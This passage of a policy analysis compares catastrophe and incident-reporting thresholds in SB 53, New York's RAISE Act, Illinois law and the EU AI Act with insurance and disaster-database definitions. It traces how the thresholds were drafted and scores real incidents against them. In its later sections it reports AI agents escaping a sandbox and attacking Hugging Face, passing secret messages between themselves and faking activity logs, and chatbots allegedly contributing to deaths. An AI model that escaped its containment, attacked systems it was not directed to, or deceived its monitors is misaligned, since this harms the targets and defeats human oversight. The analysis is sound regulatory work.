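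Under the state laws, an incident can qualify through either deaths or property damage, but harm on one test doesn't count toward the other. An incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would meet neither test. The ratio of the money threshold to the death threshold is $20 million per death in the state laws and $6.8 million in Swiss Re's definition, but these ratios are not valuations of a life. If the states did value each death at $20 million, they would assess the same incident at $1.97 billion, nearly twice the money threshold. The Swiss government's risk analysis does work this way, putting a price on each death.

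The state laws also treat a serious injury the same as a death. Presumably no legislator believes that losing a leg is as bad as dying, as the laws would imply if their thresholds were valuations. Reading Swiss Re's thresholds that way would give two values for the same life, because its general threshold for insured loss is half the one for economic loss.

The ratio determines which test a growing disaster will meet first. If an incident destroys more than $20 million of property for every person it kills or seriously injures, it will reach $1 billion before it reaches 50 victims. The valley flood did about $156 million of damage per death, so a cyberattack with a similar pattern of harm would meet the $1 billion test first. A nerve agent attack would reach 50 victims first, because it harms people and leaves buildings standing.

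The state laws also give more weight to deaths, relative to financial losses, than Swiss Re's database does. Their threshold for people is about two and a half times Swiss Re's threshold for deaths, but their threshold for money is more than seven times as high. That seems sensible for a safety law. Swiss Re's main customers are insurers, who have more reason to care about a $200 million warehouse fire that kills nobody.

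### What the AI laws leave out

The state AI laws have the same basic structure as the older definitions. Like nearly all of those definitions, they apply to one event at a time, and as in Swiss Re's database, an event can qualify through harm to people or through financial loss. But many of the older systems have features that the AI laws lack.

The most important omission is a number for likelihood. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The chance of this happening within five years is about 0.1%, which falls in the lowest band on the UK scale. It is still well above the 1 in 100,000 chance per year that UK officials once required for including a risk. An insurer holding capital for a 1-in-200-year loss could ignore it. Whether it is a "material" risk under SB 53 is unclear, so one company might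 leave it out because it is so unlikely, while another might include it because 1,000 people could die.

There are good reasons to leave a numerical probability threshold out of AI laws. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and a legal cut-off of, say, 1 in 10,000 would tempt companies to produce estimates of 1 in 11,000. But without a number, nobody outside a company can easily tell whether it has judged a risk correctly.

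The EU's AI Act is more explicit about likelihood, because it defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers must estimate both and then decide whether the risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But they choose their own criteria for what is acceptable, so this law also leaves them to set the numerical threshold.

The state laws, unlike Swiss Re and FEMA, don't adjust their money thresholds for inflation. As prices rise, the money threshold will therefore fall relative to the threshold for people. After ten years of 2.5% inflation, the ratio of $20 million per person would be worth about $15.6 million in today's money, and more incidents would qualify on money alone.

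New York and Illinois have at least created a chance to fix this. Under the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, the office administering the law must report every year from 2028 and may recommend updates to any part of it. The responsible Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. Either could suggest indexing the $1 billion figure, which California's yearly review does not cover.

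The state laws also contain no test of whether anyone can cope with the harm. A loss of $1 billion is about $25 for each resident of California and $1,734 for each resident of Wyoming, but it counts the same in both places. FEMA's statewide indicator for aid is $2.01 per person. The EU Code comes closer to a capacity test, since a risk counts as more serious under it if recovery would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time", but the company has to judge this itself.

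Finally, the state definition has only one level. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills five million both count as catastrophic, and the law attaches the same duties to the risk of each. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 while writing as much about a risk of 60 injuries as about the risk of a pandemic. The UK's scale also doesn't distinguish between events above 1,000 deaths, but it does separate moderate emergencies from very serious ones.

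The laws leave finer distinctions to the developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows those thresholds to have several tiers. Under the EU Code, each company defines its own "systemic risk tiers" in its framework. This is flexible, and developers probably know more about their models than legislators do. But one company's second tier may not match another's, so a regulator can't compare models by tier the way a minister can compare floods and pandemics on the UK's matrix.

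### Incidents below the threshold

SB 53 has a second definition, "critical safety incident", for the events that developers must report to the state. It covers four situations:

- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
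- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. Deception requires no harm, so it resembles the near misses that airlines report. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

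The states set different deadlines and recipients for incident reports. In California, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. In all three states, a developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Illinois sends its reports to the state's emergency managers and attorney general. New York's go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers.

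Companies that sign the EU Code accept reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights protections. The shorter deadlines are probably for harms that can spread while officials wait for a report, which would explain why a cybersecurity breach must be reported sooner than a death.

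The table applies these rules to some invented incidents.

| Incident | Above the state thresholds? | Report required by the states? | Deadline under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model evades its operator's control and switches off a ventilator, killing one patient | No | Yes | 10 days |
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent that kills 40 people | No | Apparently not | 10 days |
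| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | No | 5 days |
| An unsupervised model breaks into a bank and steals $900 million, but its developer could still have stopped it | No | Apparently not | 5 days |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | No | Yes | None, unless it leads to a breach or other listed harm |

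The strangest result is that, on a plain reading, the developer would not have to report the nerve agent attack. The attack's 40 deaths are below the threshold, so no catastrophic risk has materialised under the law's definition, and nobody stole the model's weights, lost control of it or was deceived by it. Yet the developer would have to report a loss of control that broke one person's arm. A court might stretch the wording to require a report, and the developer might well report the attack anyway, but the law would be better if it didn't depend on either.

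Financial losses have a similar gap. Unless somebody gets hurt or the model deceived its developer, a loss has to be reported only if it exceeds $1 billion. PCS would give a cyber event a serial number at $250 million.

Some of these gaps come from late changes to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislative session was due to end, noted that amendments had narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The bill's whistleblower protections may retain part of a wider definition, because they count unauthorised access to a model's weights that results only in property damage as a critical safety incident. An employee whose job is to assess that risk can therefore qualify for protection, even though the company would not have to report the incident.

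The gaps affect what the states can learn. California's annual summaries of critical safety incidents could include one-person accidents, episodes of deception and any full catastrophes, but may leave out attacks that kill between one and 50 people unless a developer or a member of the public volunteers a report. Those attacks would best help officials judge whether 50 is the right threshold, since they are likely to be much more common than larger ones.

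## What the drafting record shows about where the numbers came from

A shared figure such as 50 is only weak evidence that one definition comes from another. Shared wording is better evidence, especially if it is odd or mistaken, because two drafters working independently are unlikely to make the same unusual choice or error. The best evidence is a document in which a sponsor or committee names the source.

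In California those documents are mostly committee analyses, which staff write before a committee votes on a bill. Each analysis explains the bill's main provisions and includes arguments from supporters and opponents. The analyses are useful but can contain errors, because staff copy text from one to the next. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 describes the property test in both its old wording and its new one. Legislators and lobbyists also settle a lot in conversation, so an explanation may have existed even if no analysis records it.

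### SB 1047 and its $500 million

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in February 2024. It went through ten amended versions in about six months, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, was aimed at models with a "hazardous capability". Such a model could enable one of these harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without it:

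- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity.

The committee called this level of harm "substantial" but gave no source for the $500 million in its explanation of the definition. It did trace the bill's computation threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's executive order on AI. Wiener also defended that threshold, arguing that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations and already showed warning signs.

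The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that supported the bill, asked Wiener to remove the $500 million threshold. It called the figure "remarkably high" and argued that developers would struggle to apply it in early testing. The objection is fair, because a test could show that a model can break into a power company's control system but not how long the power would stay off. Whether a real attack would cost $300 million or $700 million depends mostly on the length of the outage. The threshold was still $500 million when the Assembly passed the bill in August by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024).

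In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". The new definition covered mass casualties from cyberattacks and crimes committed autonomously by AI, as well as from weapons, but it didn't say how many casualties were required. Emergency planners use "mass casualty incident" for an event with more victims than local medics can handle, but "mass casualties" is also ordinary English, so its use is weak evidence that the drafters borrowed the term from emergency planning.

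The June text had two features that SB 53 lacks. It adjusted the $500 million threshold every year for consumer prices in California, so ten years of 2.5% inflation would have raised it to $640 million. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, it counted damage from "multiple related incidents". Neither feature is good evidence of borrowing from the insurance industry, although Swiss Re indexes its thresholds and PCS groups related cyber losses. The June text also indexed the bill's $100 million threshold for the cost of training a model, so indexing looks like a general drafting habit.

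Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he objected to which models the bill covered, not to the amount of harm it specified. He thought a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

### From 100 people to 50

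Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally used the term "critical risk". By July 8, 2025, the term had become "catastrophic risk", with thresholds of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis for a hearing on July 16, described this as a high threshold that would capture "only the most dire situations". The same analysis includes an amendment lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

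The committee explained most of its important amendments. For example, it added a revenue test to spare start-ups and a 24-hour deadline because some incidents need a quick response. But it listed the change to 50 among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", and didn't give a reason or say who had asked for it. Wiener agreed to the amendment, but that doesn't show whose idea it was.

Halving a casualty threshold changes it rather than clarifying it. Replacing "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" in the property test comes closer to a clarification, because a thief can deprive somebody of property without damaging it. The amendment also specified that property could be tangible or intangible.

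Between SB 1047 and the final SB 53, the money threshold doubled, while the threshold for people went from an undefined "mass casualties" to 100 and then 50. The July amendment made the cut from 100 to 50, which doubled the ratio between SB 53's two thresholds from $10 million per person to $20 million. Part of the extra weight that SB 53 gives to casualties, compared with Swiss Re's database, therefore comes from a change that nobody explained in the analysis.

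The table compares the harm thresholds with other numbers in the two bills.

| Figure | Source or reason given where the committees explain it |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (both bills) | Biden's executive order for SB 1047, which SB 53 then matched |
| $100 million in revenue (SB 53, July 2025) | Anthropic's proposed transparency framework |
| $500 million in revenue (SB 53, September 2025) | Raised to address opponents' concerns |
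| $500 million in damage (SB 1047) | None |
| 100 people or $1 billion in damage (SB 53, early July 2025) | None |
| 50 people (SB 53, from the July 16 amendments) | None |

There is a documented history for the numbers that decide which companies the law covers, but not for those that define a catastrophe. Companies probably cared more about the coverage numbers. A developer with $300 million in revenue had a lot to gain from the higher revenue threshold, but lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 would change little for a developer that already had to assess the risk of a pandemic.

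### Where the single-incident rule came from

The single-incident rule has a much clearer history. In early July, SB 53 counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups objected in writing that this wording was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill's scope. By September, the bill referred only to a "single incident".

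The September analysis attributes a group of changes, including narrower definitions, to "opposition concerns". It doesn't link the deleted words to the Chamber's letter, but the deletion came after the Chamber had publicly objected to them. This is fairly good evidence that the final rule came from businesses that wanted a narrower law. An insurer's hours clause has a similar effect, but nothing in this exchange suggests that anyone had one in mind.

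The deletion affects cases like the $1.2 billion fraud discussed earlier. The July wording would have covered that fraud because it is plainly a "scheme". Under the final wording, a lawyer can argue that each of the 60,000 thefts was a separate incident.

The Chamber's July letter also suggested excluding six things from the definition. The September text has exclusions for three of them: publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (presumably a slip for federal operations). It still covers versions of the other three: blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. The redundant exclusion for models combined with other software may therefore have been a concession to the Chamber.

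The exclusion for public information goes back to SB 1047, which originally left out harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. In June 2024 the Assembly committee pointed out that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, since its creator could have used a knife instead. The committee narrowed the exception to publicly accessible information, but warned that such information might have come from another advanced AI. SB 53 addresses this by requiring the information to be available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The committee also named SB 1047 as one of SB 53's inspirations, so there is strong evidence that SB 53 borrowed from it.

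### Is the 50 from Swiss Re?

Swiss Re's *sigma* database counts an event as a catastrophe if it injures 50 people. This threshold is very similar to SB 53's, but probably by coincidence.

A drafter working from the *sigma* table would have had to ignore its separate threshold of 20 deaths and choose a money threshold more than seven times as high as the table's. The bill's figure was also 100 before it was changed to 50, and halving is an obvious way to lower a number.

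Disaster databases use so many round numbers that a match is easy to find. Someone who wanted a round number below 100 might consider 10, 20, 25 and 50. Ten matches EM-DAT's threshold for deaths, 20 matches Swiss Re's, and 50 matches Swiss Re's threshold for injuries. Only 25 matches none of these thresholds. The discarded 100 also matches the number of affected people that EM-DAT requires.

### What legislators compared AI with

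After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the work and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Assembly committee relied on it heavily, and Wiener presented SB 53 as carrying out its recommendations.

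The passages the committee quoted compare AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer, and with energy companies, whose internal simulations predicted lasting harm. For incident reporting, the experts pointed to systems that collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. For whistleblowers, they drew on "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity.

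These comparisons are reasonable, but they mostly concern what companies know and whether they disclose it. They can support a duty to disclose, but they don't help a legislator choose between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 500. Tobacco would be a particularly poor guide to a single-incident rule, because smoking kills people one at a time over decades.

The experts also advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. The committee's July analysis presents the definition of catastrophic risk as a response to this advice. Marginal risk can explain why the law lists particular causes, such as expert-level help with weapons, and why it excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere, but it can't explain the thresholds. Insurers reason quite differently, because a burnt warehouse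 costs the same whether the cause of the fire was new or old.

The two 2024 analyses of SB 1047 use language slightly closer to that of risk registers. Both quote a federal framework for managing AI risk, which describes risks as "high or low-probability, systemic or localized, and high- or low-impact". The UK's matrix also plots probability against impact, but the quoted passage gives no scale for either. Both analyses also quote the Center for AI Safety's statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A threshold based on that comparison would presumably have been in the millions of deaths.

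### Why reports go to the emergency office

California did clearly borrow an institution from disaster management. Besides incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services receives large developers' confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Neither bill started out this way:

| Version | Who would receive incident reports |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | A new Frontier Model Division |
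| SB 1047, as sent to the governor in September 2024 | The attorney general |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The attorney general |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The Office of Emergency Services |

In July 2025 the committee asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. It decided to make developers warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, while the attorney general continued to receive the ordinary reports. By September those reports went to the emergency office instead, and the committee gave no reason for the change in its September analysis.

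The analysis partly undermines speed as an explanation for choosing the emergency office, because it still describes law enforcement as better equipped to respond swiftly than that office may be. The sentence is nearly the same as one about the attorney general in the July analysis, so staff may have changed the name of the office without reconsidering the point. Another possible reason is the office's experience. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that the emergency office would expand its existing work on the threats generative AI poses to the state's infrastructure.

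The June 2024 version of SB 1047 was tied more closely to disaster law than SB 53 is. It would have required the Frontier Model Division to publish guidance on which AI safety events were likely to constitute a state of emergency. In California, that depends partly on whether an event is too big for any one city or county to control, so the guidance would have applied a capacity test to AI. SB 53 has no such test. It sends developers' reports to the state's disaster agency but defines what they must report separately from disaster law.

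The July 2025 amendments would also have required developers to tell the attorney general the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. That requirement had been dropped by September. An emergency office could have used such a warning to prepare, but most of the reports it will now receive are about harm that has already happened.

### New York and Illinois

The thresholds in New York's RAISE Act originally differed from those in the early July version of SB 53 by only one person. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". Both bills use that unusual last phrase, which suggests that they had a common source or that one copied the other. It doesn't show which came first, because both were moving through their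 legislatures at the same time. The California committee noted that the bills defined risks similarly but didn't explain why.

New York's later change from 100 to 50 is easier to explain. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she announced that it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the two states. The Act's definition also matches California's almost word for word. Together, these are very strong evidence that New York borrowed from California, so its change is not independent support for the lower number.

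The same caution applies to Illinois. Its later law repeats even the redundant exclusion for models combined with other software. Two legislatures could independently choose 50, but they are unlikely to have written the same unnecessary clause by chance. Illinois's drafters didn't copy everything, since they left out the exclusion for falls in share values. But the number that all three states use still comes from one decision, which California made in July 2025.

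### The EU's two terms

"Serious incident" has a close relative in the EU's product-safety law. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the same term for an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or a serious decline in somebody's health, among other things. The AI Act has the same two words in its own definition. The reporting deadlines match as well:

| Deadline | Medical devices | AI, under the EU Code |
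|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious threat to public health | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 10 days | Death | Death |
| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Serious harm to health, among other harms |

The three matching deadlines, the shared term and the similar wording make borrowing very likely. The AI Act also regulates high-risk systems much as EU law regulates other dangerous products. Borrowing would explain why one death is enough to require a report. A faulty pacemaker usually harms one patient at a time. Regulators want to hear about the first case so that they can prevent the next, and under a catastrophe threshold they would not hear about it.

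The origin of the AI Act's term "systemic risk" is harder to trace. The EU law that set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 uses the term for a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the wider economy. The AI Act also requires a significant effect on the EU market, and it requires that harm can spread through the value chain, much as one bank's failure can bring down others.

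The Digital Services Act of 2022 is a more recent possible source of the term. It requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" to things like fundamental rights, public security and public health. The AI Act's list of possible harms is much closer to the Digital Services Act's list than to anything in banking law. The term may well have passed from finance to online platforms and then to AI, but similar wording alone doesn't prove it.

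## How recorded incidents score under each definition

Real incidents rarely come with all the figures that a catastrophe definition needs. The table applies five tests to the same set of incidents:

- the software company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which did not involve AI but is a well-measured case of one software failure harming many companies at once
- the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction)
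- the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026
- deaths that lawsuits blame on chatbots, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

"Undetermined" means that the result depends on a missing figure or fact. The UK government scores harm within the UK, but the British share of these losses is unknown, so the table applies the government's bands as if all the harm had happened there. The table also applies SB 53 to incidents that happened before the law was in force.

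| Incident | PCS cyber catastrophe | Swiss Re's *sigma* | EM-DAT | UK bands | SB 53's catastrophe thresholds and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | Yes | Yes, on losses | Undetermined: no count of people needing immediate help | At least 3 for economic cost | No: no frontier model |
| Hugging Face break-in | Undetermined, but very unlikely | Undetermined, but very unlikely | No | 0 for deaths, cost undetermined | No |
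| Binance theft | Undetermined: no insured-loss figure | Yes, on economic loss | No | 4 for economic cost | Undetermined: the money test is met, but the model's role is unclear |
| Florida State shooting | No | No | No | 1 for deaths | No |
| All deaths blamed on chatbots | Undetermined: no insured-loss figure | Separate events | Separate events | No score, because the harm is not one acute event | Probably separate incidents |

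### CrowdStrike and the range of estimates

The CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, shops, hotels and government offices. The trade publication Carrier Management reported that PCS designated the outage a cyber catastrophe, meaning PCS expected at least $250 million in insured losses. PCS based the decision on a survey of people in the cyber insurance market. Verisk's 2022 guide lists cyber catastrophes, along with storms in Asia, among the events that get this lighter treatment.

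The analytics firm CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, the modelling firm Parametrix at $540 million to $1.08 billion, and the insurer Coalition at $270 million to $960 million. The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, but even $270 million is above PCS's threshold, so the event qualifies under all three estimates. If the threshold had been $500 million, the designation would have depended on which estimate was right.

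The same estimates are enough for *sigma*, which requires $68.1 million of insured loss or $136.3 million of economic loss. The full economic loss isn't needed, since it can't be smaller than the insured part. Swiss Re would still have to accept a software failure as a man-made disaster. EM-DAT needs a count of people affected rather than a loss estimate. A passenger stuck at an airport overnight probably wouldn't count, because they don't need immediate help in the sense that a flood victim does.

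SB 53 would be much harder to apply to the CrowdStrike outage, even if an AI model had caused it. A model that wrote a faulty update by mistake would not have done anything on the law's list of causes, so the outage would probably fall outside the law however much it cost. The losses also might not meet the law's $1 billion threshold. Two of the three ranges include that figure, and uninsured losses would raise the total, but the insurance broker Aon expected business interruption to be the kind of loss most directly affected, and lost income might not count as property.

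PCS's designation doesn't mean that the outage put insurers in financial trouble. An analyst at the rating agency AM Best called the outage the kind of aggregation risk that worries the industry, but expected it to reduce insurers' earnings rather than threaten their survival. Even $1.5 billion is less than 1% of the $171 billion that Verisk expects insurers to lose to catastrophes worldwide in an average year.

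### Hugging Face and the one-injury rule

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face said the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited and notes that there was no physical injury. Without a loss figure, the insurance tests give no definite result, but a $10 million clean-up would be only 4% of PCS's threshold. PCS also requires losses for more than one policyholder.

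The break-in was clearly not a catastrophe under SB 53, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had to report it as a "critical safety incident". SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures somebody, so the agents' escape from an environment meant to isolate them did not qualify, even though most people would call it a loss of control. The remaining category that could apply is for models that deceive their developer, which requires no injury but has three conditions.

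One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable in July, when outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is now much stronger. In late August the research organisation METR published an independent report on the agents. According to Mission Local, the report found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

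The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and commentators disagree about whether OpenAI's evaluation fits that description. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and that behaviour is deceiving the developer.

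Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. One could reasonably reply that an incident can demonstrate danger without causing serious harm, and that hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack is evidence of what more capable models might do. Neither side can prove its case, because the law doesn't specify how large an increase is "material".

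California's Office of Emergency Services has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR published its report, which contains the best public evidence of deception.

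Arnold and Llerena also objected that the rule is circular. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows greater risk, until they have the details. A report is meant to provide those details, but the developer has to report only if these conditions are already met.

The public learned about the break-in because the companies chose to disclose it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, which similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger either. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The harm was far below that bill's $500 million threshold, but other provisions, such as its mandatory audits, might have applied.

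### Binance and the meaning of "loss of property"

The Binance theft clearly exceeded $1 billion, so it tests the rest of SB 53's definition.

Stolen cryptocurrency probably counts as lost property, because the law covers intangible property and lists theft among the things a model might do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the law excludes falls in the value of equity, but stealing someone's coins is different from lowering a share price.

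It is less obvious how much property was lost, because Binance began to repair the damage almost immediately. It said that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The news aggregator AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026) added that $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted. This leaves at least three ways to measure the loss:

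| Measure | Amount | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all the affected assets | $6.34 billion | Yes |
| The same, minus assets frozen or intercepted | $3.49 billion | Yes |
| Assets not yet replenished, if the remaining 2% is measured by value | About $127 million | No |

The last figure would even be slightly below Swiss Re's threshold for economic loss, but it is the least sensible measure of the harm. Replacing the stolen coins in customers' accounts only moves the loss from the customers to whoever supplied the replacements. An insurer would likewise count a house that burned down, even if the owner had already rebuilt it.

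SB 53 also requires that a frontier model be involved. The thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools, but it is unclear which model the tool ran on. If the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law doesn't cover the theft. Knowing the model's name might not settle this, since developers often don't publish how much computation they used, and Kaplan's figures show that even some leading models are below that threshold.

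Even if the AI tool was a frontier model, the definition also requires that its developer's work contributed materially to the loss. The tool was one part of a months-long campaign that also included a sham recruitment process and a tampered developer tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Neither of those steps obviously needed AI, so the developer could argue that its model played only a minor part.

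That doesn't settle the question, because a contribution can be material without being the largest. If the thieves could not have reached the wallet engineers' devices without the AI tool, its contribution looks material. If the tool only saved them a few days, the case is much weaker. According to Binance's incident account, as EconoTimes summarised it, the fake recruitment, the tampered download and the AI tools together helped the attackers reach those devices, which is consistent with either possibility.

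To qualify, the model must also have carried out the theft or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If the thieves directed the tool step by step, a developer could argue that their supervision counted as human oversight. Binance could reply that it was the tool's user and had lost control of it. The statute doesn't clearly resolve this, and legislators may not have thought about hijacked tools.

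Binance would have no duty to report the theft under SB 53, because the law applies to companies that train frontier models, not to companies that only use them. The model's developer would have that duty but might not know that its model was involved.

The other tests give mixed results. The $6.3 billion theft was 46 times Swiss Re's threshold for economic loss, but Swiss Re might exclude it because stealing money moves wealth without destroying it. PCS would not count even a fully insured theft of this size if Binance were the only policyholder with a loss. On the UK scale, the whole loss of about £4.7 billion would score 4 for economic cost, but if British customers bore only 2% of it, their £95 million would score 2. EM-DAT leaves out deliberate attacks, and nobody is known to have died.

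### Deaths blamed on chatbots

Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users becoming delusional, killing themselves or committing violent crimes. One of the lawsuits, described in Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), alleges that the chatbot guided a teenager to suicide.

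Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT aided "deadly rampages" and drove vulnerable people to suicide (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The state has also opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting. The shooting killed two people and injured several others, according to the Florida Attorney General.

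Even if all of them are true, the shooting was far below SB 53's threshold. Its two deaths would also be too few to meet the death thresholds of *sigma* or EM-DAT, and would score 1 on the UK's scale for deaths.

Adding cases together could change the result, but the single-incident rule makes that difficult. If courts found that a chatbot had caused 60 suicides in 60 different homes over two years, the total would be above 50, but a developer would argue that these were 60 incidents with one death each. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also counted harm from a "course of conduct". Under that draft, the families' lawyers could have argued that keeping a dangerous product on the market was a single course of conduct.

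SB 53's list of causes is a second problem. It covers a model acting without supervision in a way that would be murder or assault if a human did it, but encouraging someone's suicide might not fit either crime. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to report the deaths individually, because a chatbot talking to a user in the ordinary way has not obviously escaped anyone's control. The EU's rule for serious incidents, which a single death can trigger, fits these cases better.

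PCS's common-source rule for cyber events could add up cases like these, but only their insured losses, so the number of deaths wouldn't matter.

A rule that added the cases together would also have to deal with causation. It is usually clear that a flood killed the people found in the water. But some users of a widely used chatbot will discuss suicide with it and later kill themselves for unrelated reasons. Counting every suicide by a user who had discussed it with the chatbot would therefore overstate the harm, and counting only the deaths over which families have sued could understate it.

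### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, although the state agency that receives incident reports had found the attack too minor to require a report.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequately monitoring them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

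The state can win on these claims without proving that anyone died or that the damage reached $1 billion. Xinhua explained that a public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. PCS's requirement that a storm affect a "significant" number of policyholders is somewhat similar, since both tests concern how many are affected and neither sets a minimum number.

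The money at stake is hard to predict. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which would probably matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

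The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near future. It cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence of dangerous practices, but the state's case doesn't depend on the attack having been a catastrophe.

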